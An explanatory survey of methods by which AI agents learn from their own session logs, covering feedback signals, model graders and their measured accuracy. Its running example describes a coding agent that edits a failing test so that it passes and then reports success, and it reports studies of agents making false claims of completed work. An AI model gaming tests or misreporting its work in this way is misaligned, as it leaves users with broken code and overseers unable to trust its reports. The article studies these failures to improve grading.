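# Self-distillation for agents: learning from their own session logs without human labels

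## What it means for an agent to learn from its own logs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. It reads the results and chooses its next action. Each session produces a session log, a full record of the user's requests and replies, the agent's text and actions, and the outputs of its tools. Self-distillation for agents is a family of methods that try to use these logs to improve behaviour in later sessions, without a person marking what was good or bad in them.

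*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) points out that conversations with users are among the most abundant data language models produce. Developers typically discard them. *Echo* (2026) describes raw interaction logs as full of trial and error and low in information. *CARE* (2026), which trains customer-service agents on production logs, describes a worse problem, in which a conversation reads fluently but the agent takes an action that contradicts the state of the business. Learning from these logs therefore requires sorting good sessions from bad ones, and in these methods the model does much of the sorting itself.

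### A running example

A user asks a coding agent to fix a failing date test in a billing module. The agent runs the test, reads the failure, and edits the test instead of the function, so that the test accepts the date the function already returns. It reruns the tests, which pass, and reports success. The user replies, "You changed the test. Fix the function."

Nobody has labelled this session, but its log contains plenty of conflicting evidence about whether the agent succeeded. The last tool output shows a clean pass, and the agent says in its closing message that it fixed the problem, but the user's seven-word message contradicts both. If the user had closed the window without sending that message, the log would look much like one from a successful session.

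### Tokens, policies and distillation

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, one token is picked, and the process repeats. An agent produces its actions the same way, since a command to open a file, for example, is also a string of tokens.

Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token in a given state. For plain text, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text the model has written so far. An agent's state also includes what its tools returned and any memory it can see. The trajectory is the sequence of the agent's actions and observations in one task.

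Training changes a policy's behaviour by changing its weights, the learned numbers inside the network. Text in the model's context can also change its behaviour without changing the weights, which is called in-context learning. If the coding agent sees the user's complaint and tries again, it will probably go to the function. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a user asks whether water is wet and demands a YES or NO answer. The model answers "YES, water is wet" and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." The researchers then compare the probability the model gives to each token of its own answer with and without the complaint in context. If adding the complaint lowers a token's probability, the complaint counts against that token.

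Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the token probabilities of another, the teacher. A full set of probabilities carries more information than a single correct answer, because it also ranks the alternatives. To measure how far student and teacher differ, most of this work uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over tokens drawn from a distribution p, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the token is under p than under q:

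KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ p(i) · log( p(i) / q(i) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the coding agent is choosing which file to open and only two choices matter (the numbers here are invented). The ordinary model, which does not see the user's reply, gives 0.8 to the test file and 0.2 to the file with the function. The informed model, which is the same model with the reply in view, gives 0.1 and 0.9. In natural logarithms, the divergence of the ordinary model from the informed one is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If training moves the ordinary model to 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence falls to about 0.15. Swapping the two distributions in the starting case gives 1.15 instead of 1.36. If the ordinary model (the student) cannot match the informed one (the teacher) exactly, the order used in training also affects which compromise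 it settles on.

The example follows the pattern of self-distillation, which trains a model to behave without some extra context as it would with that context. The teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher is given the extra context. When that context shows what happened later, such as a user reply, an error message or a lesson from the session, the teacher is called a hindsight teacher. The extra context is called privileged context because the teacher has it during training but the deployed model will not.

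Training is on-policy when it uses outputs sampled from the current version of the model. A log is on-policy when the agent writes it, but Song and Zheng note that it goes stale as training changes the model.

### The loop in five steps

1. Record. The developer keeps the whole session, including what came after the agent thought it had finished. Kleine Buening and colleagues cut each conversation into triples of the history so far, the model's response and the user's next message. In the billing session the next message is the only place where anyone objects.

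2. Detect signals. A signal is anything in the log that is evidence of how well the agent did. The billing log has at least three: the passing tests, the edit to a test file in a session about a bug, and the user's correction.

3. Grade. A grader, meaning a model that reads the log, decides whether or how well the agent did the task. If the grader is the same model that did the work, its verdict is a self-grade. A grader that stops reading at the green test output will pass the billing session, which makes a false acceptance: a failed session marked as a success.

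4. Extract what should change. A grade of "failure" does not locate the fault. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) gives the case of an agent that fails at step 15 because of a decision at step 3, and observes that a successful run can still waste steps. In the billing session the complaint comes at the end, but the damage began when the agent opened the wrong file. One possible result is a lesson, a short written rule for later sessions: when a test fails, repair the code under test, and leave the test alone unless the user asks. (Some developers call it dreaming when an agent does this work between sessions.)

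5. Store it. The result goes into the weights or into files that the agent reads later. The changed agent returns to work, and its new logs feed the next round.

Real systems merge or skip some of these steps. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, keep grading and extraction separate: a model first labels the trajectory a success or a failure, and the label determines whether the next prompt is used to extract strategies worth repeating or pitfalls. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, have no separate grading step. Their model reads each trajectory, including text feedback, and adds the knowledge it judges transferable to the notes from earlier trajectories. *DENSE* (2026) also uses no outcome label, and builds feedback for a second attempt from the task description, the observations and the execution trace. The method of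 Kleine Buening and colleagues doesn't produce a written lesson, because the shift in token probabilities after the user's reply serves as signal, grade and extraction at once.

*ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's performance can collapse over successive cycles of learning from its own logs.

### Weights or a memory store

This literature uses "distil" in two senses. In the strict sense, self-distillation changes the model's weights, and the text that prompted the change can then be discarded. In the loose sense, a model distils lessons from experience by writing them into a memory store, meaning files outside the weights that an agent reads and writes across sessions. ReasoningBank does this and leaves the weights unchanged. Each item in its store has a title, a one-sentence description and a body. For a new task, the system finds the most similar past experiences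 and adds their items to the agent's instructions.

A memory store would hold the sentence about leaving tests alone, which helps the coding agent only if the system retrieves it at the right moment and the model follows it. After successful training, the agent would tend to change the function rather than the tests, even without that sentence in its context.

People can read, correct or delete a written lesson, provided they know which session it came from. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation* argues that without this record nobody can debug bad guidance. A change to the weights has no comparable text to delete. But written lessons take up room. In a talk on *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues objected that with in-context learning, "context grows and learning is transient." Dong and colleagues tested an agent on two small text games whose rules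 it had to discover. Its pass rate rose as notes accumulated and then levelled off, which they attribute to the notes filling the context window. Training the notes into the weights raised the pass rate above that plateau.

An agent can also use the two stores in sequence. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a model solves problems, writes lessons from its own solutions without seeing the correct answers, and uses those lessons as context for new problems. The lessons are then trained into its weights. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) formulates the ideal version of this last step as minimizing a KL divergence over whole trajectories, so that a student without past experience in its context acts as the original model does with that experience in its context.

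### What "without human labels" means

"Without human labels" means that nobody reads the logs to grade them. It does not mean that the model learns from nothing, or that no human ever contributed. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses "self" to exclude continuing human annotation and manual correction, but allows verifiers, critics, reward models and even separate teacher models, as long as the loop runs automatically once deployed.

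The information comes from three sources. The first is the environment, meaning whatever the agent acts on. In Dong and colleagues' setting, the game returns text indicating that a move was illegal or led into a hole. Hübotter and colleagues use runtime errors and failed test cases from programming problems, which can show both that something went wrong and what it was. In business use, the environment may supply the outcome directly. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) lists production success events and downstream acceptance among the signals that an agent may already emit.

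Users' ordinary reactions are another source of information. Users complain, rephrase, paste in an error, or ask for a shorter version. The person who wrote "You changed the test" wanted a working billing module and was not rating anything. These reactions are still human information, and often the best in the log, but they depend on the user noticing the fault and bothering to reply.

The remaining source of feedback is the model's own judgement. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) prints the prompt for its version of ReasoningBank. The model receives the request and the finished trajectory, without any hidden reward or evaluator output, and must judge whether the agent completed the task and give a short rationale. The same model then writes the memory items based on that judgement. Unlike an error message or a complaint, this judgement adds no new observation of the world, but it can still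 be useful because a model may recognise on rereading a mistake it made while writing.

In practice, the line between human labels and other signals is not sharp. Someone wrote the billing tests, so a passing test reflects human knowledge of what the function should do, unless the agent has edited the test. *Semantic Feature Analysis* includes a mode for tasks with no outcome signal, which runs one task many times and clusters the behaviours. A model or an expert user then picks the desirable cluster, and that single choice labels every run in the cluster. If an expert makes the choice, it is a human label, though one that takes very little effort. The paper's experiments instead used the benchmark's own pass/fail ratings, so nobody had to annotate runs, but a company whose agent does open-ended work may have no such ratings.

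### Neighbouring methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also adjusts a model towards what people want. People compare or rate outputs specifically for training, and the developer usually fits a reward model to their judgments. Yang and colleagues stress RLHF's reliance on carefully curated supervision. Learning from logs uses whatever evidence the sessions contain, which is cheaper but much less controlled.

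Distillation from a larger model also trains a student to imitate a teacher, but that teacher already performs better than the student. Hübotter and colleagues point out that a developer who wants to go beyond existing models often has no such teacher. A hindsight teacher has the same weights as its student, at least at the start, so its advantage has to come from the privileged context and the model's ability to use it.

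Revising an answer within one session is the easiest of the three to confuse with the loop, because both can begin with the same message. When the user objects, the agent repairs the function, and the session goes better. But the next session starts with the same weights and, without a memory store, the agent is just as likely to edit the test.

### Early history

Most of the techniques existed by early 2023. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) trained a model to act without its instructions as it had acted with them, with teacher and student starting as the same network. On ten language tasks, the student's text-overlap score rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher, which could see the instructions. Snell and colleagues credit narrower forms of the idea to Askell and colleagues (2021) and Choi and colleagues (2022). *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues,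 2022) fine-tuned a model on those of its own written explanations that had reached the right answer. When the model failed, it was given the answer as a hint and then trained on its new explanation as if there had been no hint. This is a clear forerunner of the hindsight teacher, although it needed an answer key. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) left the weights unchanged. One model acted, an evaluator scored the attempt, and a third component wrote a reflection into memory for the next try. The agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text simulation, using a hand-written rule that judged an attempt to have gone wrong if the agent repeated the same action to no effect or took more than 30 actions. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that without such a rule, the method depends on how well the model can evaluate its own work.

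## Signals of success and failure in a session log

An event in a session log is a useful signal only if it happens more often, or less often, after bad work than after good work. The bigger the difference, the stronger the signal. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, measured this difference for repeated requests in the logs of a business-analysis agent that their team runs. When the agent failed to deliver an answer, the user's next message repeated the request 51.5% of the time, compared with 12.6% after a delivered answer. Repeated requests were about four times as common after a failure, but a repeated request doesn't prove that the agent failed. Only 3.6% of turns failed, so if users wrote back equally often in both cases, about 13 in 100 repeated requests followed a failed delivery. Some of the other 87 may have followed answers that were delivered but poor.

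### Kinds of signal

Tool outputs are the most plentiful signal in a session log. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging, and these contain 2 million tool calls against 229,000 user prompts. Error messages, exit codes and test results take no extra work to collect. But they show only how a command went, and a command can succeed even when the agent's plan is wrong. Ren and Ahn examined 107 sessions closely and found some problem in 55 of them, while checks on whether the agent had run correctly flagged only six.

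The agent's own closing report is a weak signal of whether a session succeeded. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from the SWE-chat sessions with the record of what the agent had done, and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In a separate set of claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated success, sometimes when the agent had made real edits and checks had passed.

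User corrections are more informative, but they describe single turns better than whole sessions. Users in SWE-chat pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Yet a model that rated each session from 0 to 100 scored 87.5% of them at 50 or more, so in most sessions the agent apparently recovers after being corrected. However, *SWE-Together* (2026), which replays real coding sessions with a simulated user, found that stronger agents needed markedly fewer corrections.

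Whether users keep or undo an agent's edits is a signal separate from what they type. In SWE-chat, about 59% of the code that agents wrote survived into users' commits (saved versions of a project). The share rose to 65% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code, but Baumann and colleagues warn that users in those sessions may have checked the code less. A user who commits the billing module without reading the changes would appear to endorse the edited test.

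Users rarely give thanks or other praise, and they sometimes give it for the wrong reasons, as the 2025 study below found. Leaving is ambiguous because users close the window both when they give up and when they have what they need. Returning is ambiguous too. In Ren and Ahn's logs, users returned within a week more often after a failure (79.1%) than after a success (60.4%), because many were retrying the failed request. When the researchers discounted those repeats, users no longer returned more often after a failure.

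### Evaluative and directive signals

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that trains agents while people use them, divides signals into evaluative and directive ones. An evaluative signal shows how good an action was, and the system reduces it to a score of +1, 0 or −1. A directive signal indicates what the agent should have done instead, and it has to be expressed in words. "Thanks, looks good" is purely evaluative, while an error message that points to a particular line is both. Nearly every turn yields some evaluative signal, but only some turns contain a usable directive one.

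*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much more a complaint helps when it explains the fault or how to fix it. A model planted one fault in each good answer in a set and wrote three increasingly detailed complaints about it. A second model then tried to repair the answer. Qwen3-8B, a small model, repaired 49% of the answers without a complaint, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. The larger Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86% without a complaint and 96% with the most detailed one.

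The billing session contains both kinds:

| Event in the log | Evaluative reading | Directive content |
|---|---|---|
| The date test fails at the start | None, since the agent has not acted yet | Shows which date the function gets wrong |
| The edit to the test file saves without error | Looks good | None |
| The tests pass on the rerun | Looks good | None |
| The agent reports success | Weakly good | None |
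| "You changed the test. Fix the function." | Bad | Repair the function and leave the test alone |

The passing test is a false signal of success. A pass is normally evidence that a function works because a correct function is more likely to pass than a broken one. After the agent edited the test, the broken function was certain to pass, and a properly repaired one would have failed. Running the original test on the final code would still have provided good evidence.

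A model that reads the log can easily miss this. The scoring prompt in OpenClaw-RL instructs the judge to treat any successful, non-error tool output as proof that the action worked. By that rule, the two steps that did the damage, the edit to the test and the rerun, each score +1, and only the closing message, which the user answered, scores −1.

### Prompting a model to find them

The idea of learning from replies is older than today's chat models. *Dialog-based Language Learning* (2016) argued that almost any reply from a conversation partner carries a training signal. The first full statement for the logs of modern chat models came from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. They started with 300 multi-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 models. After filtering, 223 remained,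 and 77 of these contained feedback, 101 pieces in all:

- 37 repeated or rephrased the request
- 24 asked for clarification that the answer should have included
- 18 pointed out an error and gave information about the fix
- 13 only pointed out an error
- 9 were positive

The imbalance is no surprise, since correcting the model helps the user get a better answer and thanking it does not.

Their prompt lists these five patterns with a short example of each, and the model must return the pattern and the user's exact words. For the billing session, the correct output would be the third pattern and the seven-word message. A script then discards any quotation that doesn't appear in a user message. With Mixtral-8x7B, the method returned 134 pieces of feedback, of which 58 were correct. Its precision was therefore 0.43 (the share of its finds that were correct), and its recall was 0.58 (the share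 of the real feedback that it found).

The list of patterns was essential. When the researchers worked without it and asked only for text that revealed the user's satisfaction, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched the human annotations. It often quoted the user's opening request, which can't be feedback. Asking the model for its confidence didn't help either, because it gave the top score to more than 96% of the passages it returned.

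A 7-billion-parameter model tuned on answers that had drawn positive feedback beat its untuned version in 78% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. The same model tuned on random chats won 75%, so little of the gain came from selecting for positive feedback.

WildChat, another public collection used in this work, holds about a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their logs. Its users mostly brought everyday tasks, while many LMSYS users were testing the models. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) filtered WildChat by giving GPT-4 nine criteria for satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine for dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. GPT-4 found signals in 12.8% of the 148,715 multi-turn conversations, and the finished dataset has 20,281 examples. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4's agreement with human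 annotators was 0.69 for satisfaction but only 0.50 for dissatisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who later trained on the dataset, found that about 6,000 of its conversations had no user follow-up, so it isn't purely a record of user reactions.

### The 2025 study of user feedback

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested the 2024 claims more strictly. They labelled every user turn after the first in 75 conversations from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, whereas the earlier annotations had marked only the turns with feedback.

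Feedback was very common, especially late in a conversation. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second turns contained some, as did 85 of 86 turns from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS the counts were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. These rates probably overstate how common feedback is. The LMSYS conversations came from the 2024 annotations, so they were already known to contain feedback, and 34 conversations is a small sample of WildChat. The definition is also broad enough to include asking for a missing detail. Shi and colleagues found feedback in only 12.8% of conversations, also from WildChat, so the rate depends heavily on the definition and on who applies it. Late turns are a biased sample too, because users who got what they wanted early had less reason to continue.

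Liu and colleagues then wrote a new detection prompt for GPT-4o-mini, with worked examples. On whole conversations, it found 36% of the feedback turns, up from 27% with the 2024 prompt, but precision fell from 76% to 61%. Their larger analysis of what leads users to give feedback relies on this detector, so its findings are tentative.

That analysis compared praised prompts, prompts that drew complaints, and random prompts, with 1,000 of each from both collections. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in every group, so they explain few of the complaints. Praised prompts were slightly more toxic than the rest, and the researchers who read them found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests. In LMSYS, praised prompts also had the lowest quality scores, and many were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. In WildChat, praised prompts scored slightly higher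 than random ones. A system that reinforces responses because users praised them would therefore reinforce some compliance with harmful requests.

For the training experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to old prompts, seeing either the prompt alone or the prompt and the user's complaint. Two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, were then trained on the new answers. The baseline, KTO, instead trained the models toward original answers that drew praise and away from those that drew complaints. The table gives the results for WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer and harder ones.

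| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as plain rewards (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

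Using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench's short questions but clearly hurt performance on WildBench's hard ones. With LMSYS data, it hurt WildBench performance again, and only Vicuna improved on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows such instructions less closely. Because a stronger model wrote the new answers, the experiment tests whether feedback improves ordinary distillation. It doesn't show what a model could learn from the same complaints by itself.

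Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in their 2026 paper that the feedback was useful and the graders had missed its benefit. They selected cases with planted faults that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only when given the complaint. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the fixed answer in just 55% of these cases. This explanation fits one of the 2025 results well. When a reward model compared LMSYS answers written with and without the complaint, it preferred the answer written with the complaint 19% of the time if given only the original request, and 48% if also given the complaint. The explanation accounts less well for the drop on WildBench, where the trained models were answering new questions that nobody had complained about.

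### What silence is worth

Most answers draw no explicit reaction, and it's tempting to count those as successes. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 responses, of which 200 are bad, and users complain about 30% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. (These rates are invented.)

| | Bad | Good | Total | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User complains | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| User is silent | 140 | 760 | 900 | 15.6% |
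| All responses | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

In a log of 1,000 responses, 20% of which are bad, users complain about 100. The bad share is 60% among those 100 responses and falls only to 15.6% among the 900 that draw no complaint. If the developer trains on those 900 as successes, 140 of the examples will be bad responses. The bad share among responses without complaints would fall to 5% only if users complained about 80% of bad responses.

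In practice, a response counts as silent when the detector finds no complaint. If the detector catches 36% of complaints, as in the 2025 study, and raises no false alarms, 964 responses count as silent and about 178 of them (18.5%) are bad. That is close to the rate among all responses.

The assumed 30% may even be too high. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot in which annotators marked 48 errors but users gave feedback only 11 times. Their 2024 categories leave out users who ignore an error and carry on, because recognising that case requires already knowing that the answer was wrong.

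The missing reactions are not random either. Ren and Ahn point out that users whose requests fail silently are the first to leave, so they mark a session with no later evidence as unknown. The average recorded session in SWE-chat scored 73 out of 100, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that the true average would be 51 if 30% of all sessions were abandoned, went unrecorded and deserved a zero.

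### Hard cases

A user who sees the tests pass may write "Perfect, thank you!" even though the function is wrong. OpenClaw-RL's prompt would score this reply +1. The reply is good evidence that the user was satisfied, but not that the function works, because the user has seen no more than the agent has. Another user may notice the fault and write, "Lovely, could the function return the right date as well?", which reports the fault in an approving tone. The pushback prompt in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, therefore instructs the model not to judge "from the tone alone". Some users just politely repeat their request in different words. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) found dissatisfaction easier to detect when the detector read the user's previous message together with the current one, which would help it recognize such repeats.

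Feedback is harder to score when users change their minds. For example, an agent repairs a function as asked, and the user then writes, "Actually, use the invoice date instead of the payment date." OpenClaw-RL's prompt defines a change request as negative feedback, never as a neutral new instruction, so the correct repair scores −1. The rules in *SWE-WhatIf* do not count information that the agent could not have had as pushback. The choice between these approaches depends partly on the purpose. An agent that serves one person should perhaps learn that this person prefers invoice dates, but a model that serves everyone should not. For a 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real feedback, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to every user who might ask the same question. Their example of feedback that does not apply to everyone is a user asking for a pasta recipe and then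 saying that it should be vegan.

Finally, the user may be wrong. Suppose the agent's repaired function gives February 2100 28 days, and the user objects that it should have 29. The function is right, since 2100 is not a leap year. But the message is still a clear correction with a specific direction, and a grader using any of the prompts described above would record it as one, because none of them includes a check on whether the objection is sound. In the worked example, 40 of the 100 complaints concern good responses. A grader can verify a claim about the calendar on its own, but not a claim about how the user's company bills its customers.

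### Combining signals in agent logs

Some 2026 systems combine several signals into one decision about a session. *TRACE* (2026) multiplies each signal's weight by the detector's confidence and takes the highest product as the session's score. Thumbs-down ratings, tool failures and abrupt endings have a weight of 1.0. Signals inferred from the conversation, such as rephrasing or a sudden change of topic, have a weight of 0.8 or 0.5. A session is diagnosed if it scores at least 0.7 or contains any signal from the first group. A signal with weight 0.8 and confidence 0.9 scores 0.72, which is enough. Signals with weight 0.5 are never enough on their own, however many there are, because the method doesn't add them up. The rule for the first group seems too loose, since agents often hit an error and recover, and an abrupt ending can mean that the user was finished.

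If the user had left without replying, the billing session would contain none of these signals. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector that doesn't need a user's reaction. It splits the agent's report into claims and compares each with the record of the work. In the billing session, it would have to compare the claim of a fix with a log showing that only the test file changed. On 419 real reports, the detector scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that balances precision and recall across faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Because the detector looks for false reports, it would pass an agent that failed and admitted it.

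## How a model grades a whole session, and how often it is wrong

The signals in a log often conflict, but a grader has to give the whole session one verdict. Whether that verdict is right for the billing session depends on what the developer asks the grader to produce and which parts of the log it reads.

### Forms of grading

The simplest grade is pass or fail. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for graders, uses a typical prompt. The model receives the instruction and the trajectory, looks for errors, explains its reasoning, and ends with TRUE or FALSE.

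A score, such as a rating or a probability of success, gives more detail than a pass-or-fail verdict, but a developer still has to choose a cut-off to sort sessions into good and bad. One of the graders that Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested in *AgentRewardBench* rates each session from 1 to 5 and counts 4 or 5 as a success. Raising the cut-off lets fewer failures through but rejects more real successes, without making the grader any better at telling the two apart.

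A rubric splits the question into written criteria, and the grader marks each one. For the billing session, the criteria could be that the function returns the right date and that the test file is unchanged. People and models can agree closely on narrow criteria like these. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone agents on personalised tasks. Over 100 trajectories, a model's marks on single criteria matched human annotators' marks 95.7% of the time.

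A rubric helps only if it names the right things, though. Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillTV-Bench*, gave graders 203 trajectories from work such as office tasks and software engineering, and kept the known outcomes hidden. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a balanced accuracy of 56% when it graded directly and 53% when it used a rubric generated for each task. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50%.)

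Step-by-step grading covers how the agent reached the final state, which a check of the final state alone leaves out. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the grader has to identify the subgoal behind each step and decide whether that subgoal was feasible at that point and whether the agent made progress on it. In the billing session, a step-by-step grade could mark reading the failure as progress and editing the test as the point where the work went wrong. That would help with extracting a lesson, but it requires many more judgements, and each can be mistaken.

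A grader can also compare two attempts at the same task and pick the better one. This needs no cut-off, but the grader will pick a winner even if both attempts failed, for example if one weakens the date test and the other deletes it. Comparisons help when at least one attempt is good. When Han and colleagues used their best grader to choose among stored attempts, the chosen attempt had succeeded 22.9% of the time with one to choose from and 45.5% with ten. Ordinary logs usually contain one attempt per request, so the developer would have to rerun the task to get the others.

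Finally, several graders can vote. Suppose three graders each accept 90% of successes and 30% of failures. A majority vote accepts 97% of successes and only 22% of failures if their mistakes are independent, but changes nothing if they all make the same mistakes. In *SkillTV-Bench*, a vote of three different models had a balanced accuracy of 57.6%, while the best of the three had 58.6% alone. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to predict whether they would succeed at coding tasks. Before any work began, all three gave the same answer on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared answers were right.

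### What the grader reads

The billing session gets a different grade depending on which part of the record the grader relies on:

| What the grader relies on | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's closing message | Pass | The agent reports a fix |
| The last test output | Pass | Every test passes |
| The changes to the files | Fail | The agent changed the test and left the function alone |
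| The original test, run on the final code | Fail | The function still returns the wrong date |

A grader that relies on the agent's summary makes a false acceptance here, while one that reads the file changes does not. Lù and colleagues found false acceptances of this kind among the errors of a GPT-4o grader. One agent had to apply a search filter, failed several times, and then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The grader repeated the claim and passed the session. Another user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row and described it as the right one, and the grader, which had no screenshot, accepted the description.

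In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested how well graders catch such claims in simulated customer service, where a database shows whether the agent really changed a booking or issued a refund. Five models graded conversations in which the agent had either done the work or falsely claimed to have done it. Advani measured AUROC, the chance that a grader scores a random real success above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.58 with the full conversation. Removing the agent's closing message raised this to 0.64, the highest result for any model and prompt. A checklist didn't help, and a full specification of the task brought no improvement beyond that from removing the message.

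The graders rated failures that the agent admitted as far more likely to be failures than false claims of success, which suggests that they were responding to the agent's wording. The test was deliberately hard because the main comparison left out admitted failures, and sessions in both remaining groups tended to end confidently. An ordinary log would also include the easier cases.

A randomized experiment found no such harm from the agent's account. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) had three models grade code patches for 100 software issues. The models saw each patch with the final message of the agent that wrote it, with an unrelated message from the same agent, or with no message. Adding the agent's own message changed the false acceptance rate by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. These graders could always read the patch itself,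 and a summary may mislead a grader most when the grader can't easily check it against something else. That would explain the results of both studies, although their tasks and models also differed.

Showing the grader more of the session often helps, up to a point. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared grading methods on phone tasks. Depending on the model, a method that showed only the last screen was right 76% to 84% of the time, and a simple method that showed 48 screenshots from across the session was right 85% to 91% of the time. But at roughly equal cost, 192 very small screenshots did worse than 16 larger ones. Adding the agent's reasoning to three screenshots raised one model's accuracy by 1.7 points and left another's unchanged, so an agent's account can contain useful information as well as false claims.

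In *SkillTV-Bench*, giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 tools and access to the agent's files raised its balanced accuracy as a grader only from 56.0% to 56.8%. It reached 63.4% with a written procedure that required it to plan its checks, carry them out and record what it found. Han and colleagues had refined that procedure on cases with known outcomes, so the improvement came partly from outside labels.

### Anthropic's Outcomes

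Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes Outcomes, a rubric-grading feature of the company's platform for running agents. The developer writes a rubric that describes a successful result, and the agent works towards it. A separate grader then compares the output with the rubric in its own context window, so the agent's reasoning can't influence the grader. If the work falls short, the grader points out what needs to change and the agent tries again. A criterion can be as simple as requiring a spreadsheet to have a price column with numbers in it, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. The agent revises its work up to three times by default, and the developer can raise the limit to 20.

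For the billing task, a grader using a rubric that required only passing tests would accept the edited test. If the rubric also required the original test file to stay unchanged, the grader would reject the edit, provided it could see the file. Grading in a separate context window removes the agent's own account as a source of error, but the model can still make mistakes of its own. If the same model does the work and the grading, it may also favour its own output.

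Each retry gives a weak grader another chance to accept a wrong result. Suppose an agent can't do a task, and the grader has a 30% chance of accepting each wrong attempt. If those chances were independent, the grader would have a 76% chance of accepting at least one of the first four attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a grader that spots a fault once will probably spot it again, and its comments may help the agent fix it.

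Anthropic reports that agents using Outcomes had task success rates up to 10 percentage points higher than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. In the company's internal benchmarks, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. These figures measure how much the whole loop helps, but not how often the grader accepts failed work, which a developer would need to know before using its verdicts to choose training data.

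### Measured accuracy

*AgentRewardBench* was an early large test of graders on agent sessions. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 sessions from four models on five sets of web tasks, and six experts labelled them for success, side effects and repeated actions. They then tested 12 model graders, mostly on precision, the share of accepted sessions that really succeeded. GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%, and accepted 83.1% of the real successes.

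Hand-written rules had the opposite problem. Their precision was 83.8%, but they recognised only 55.9% of successes. In one task, a user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent named the right park in a full sentence, but the rule rejected the answer because it required the park's name alone.

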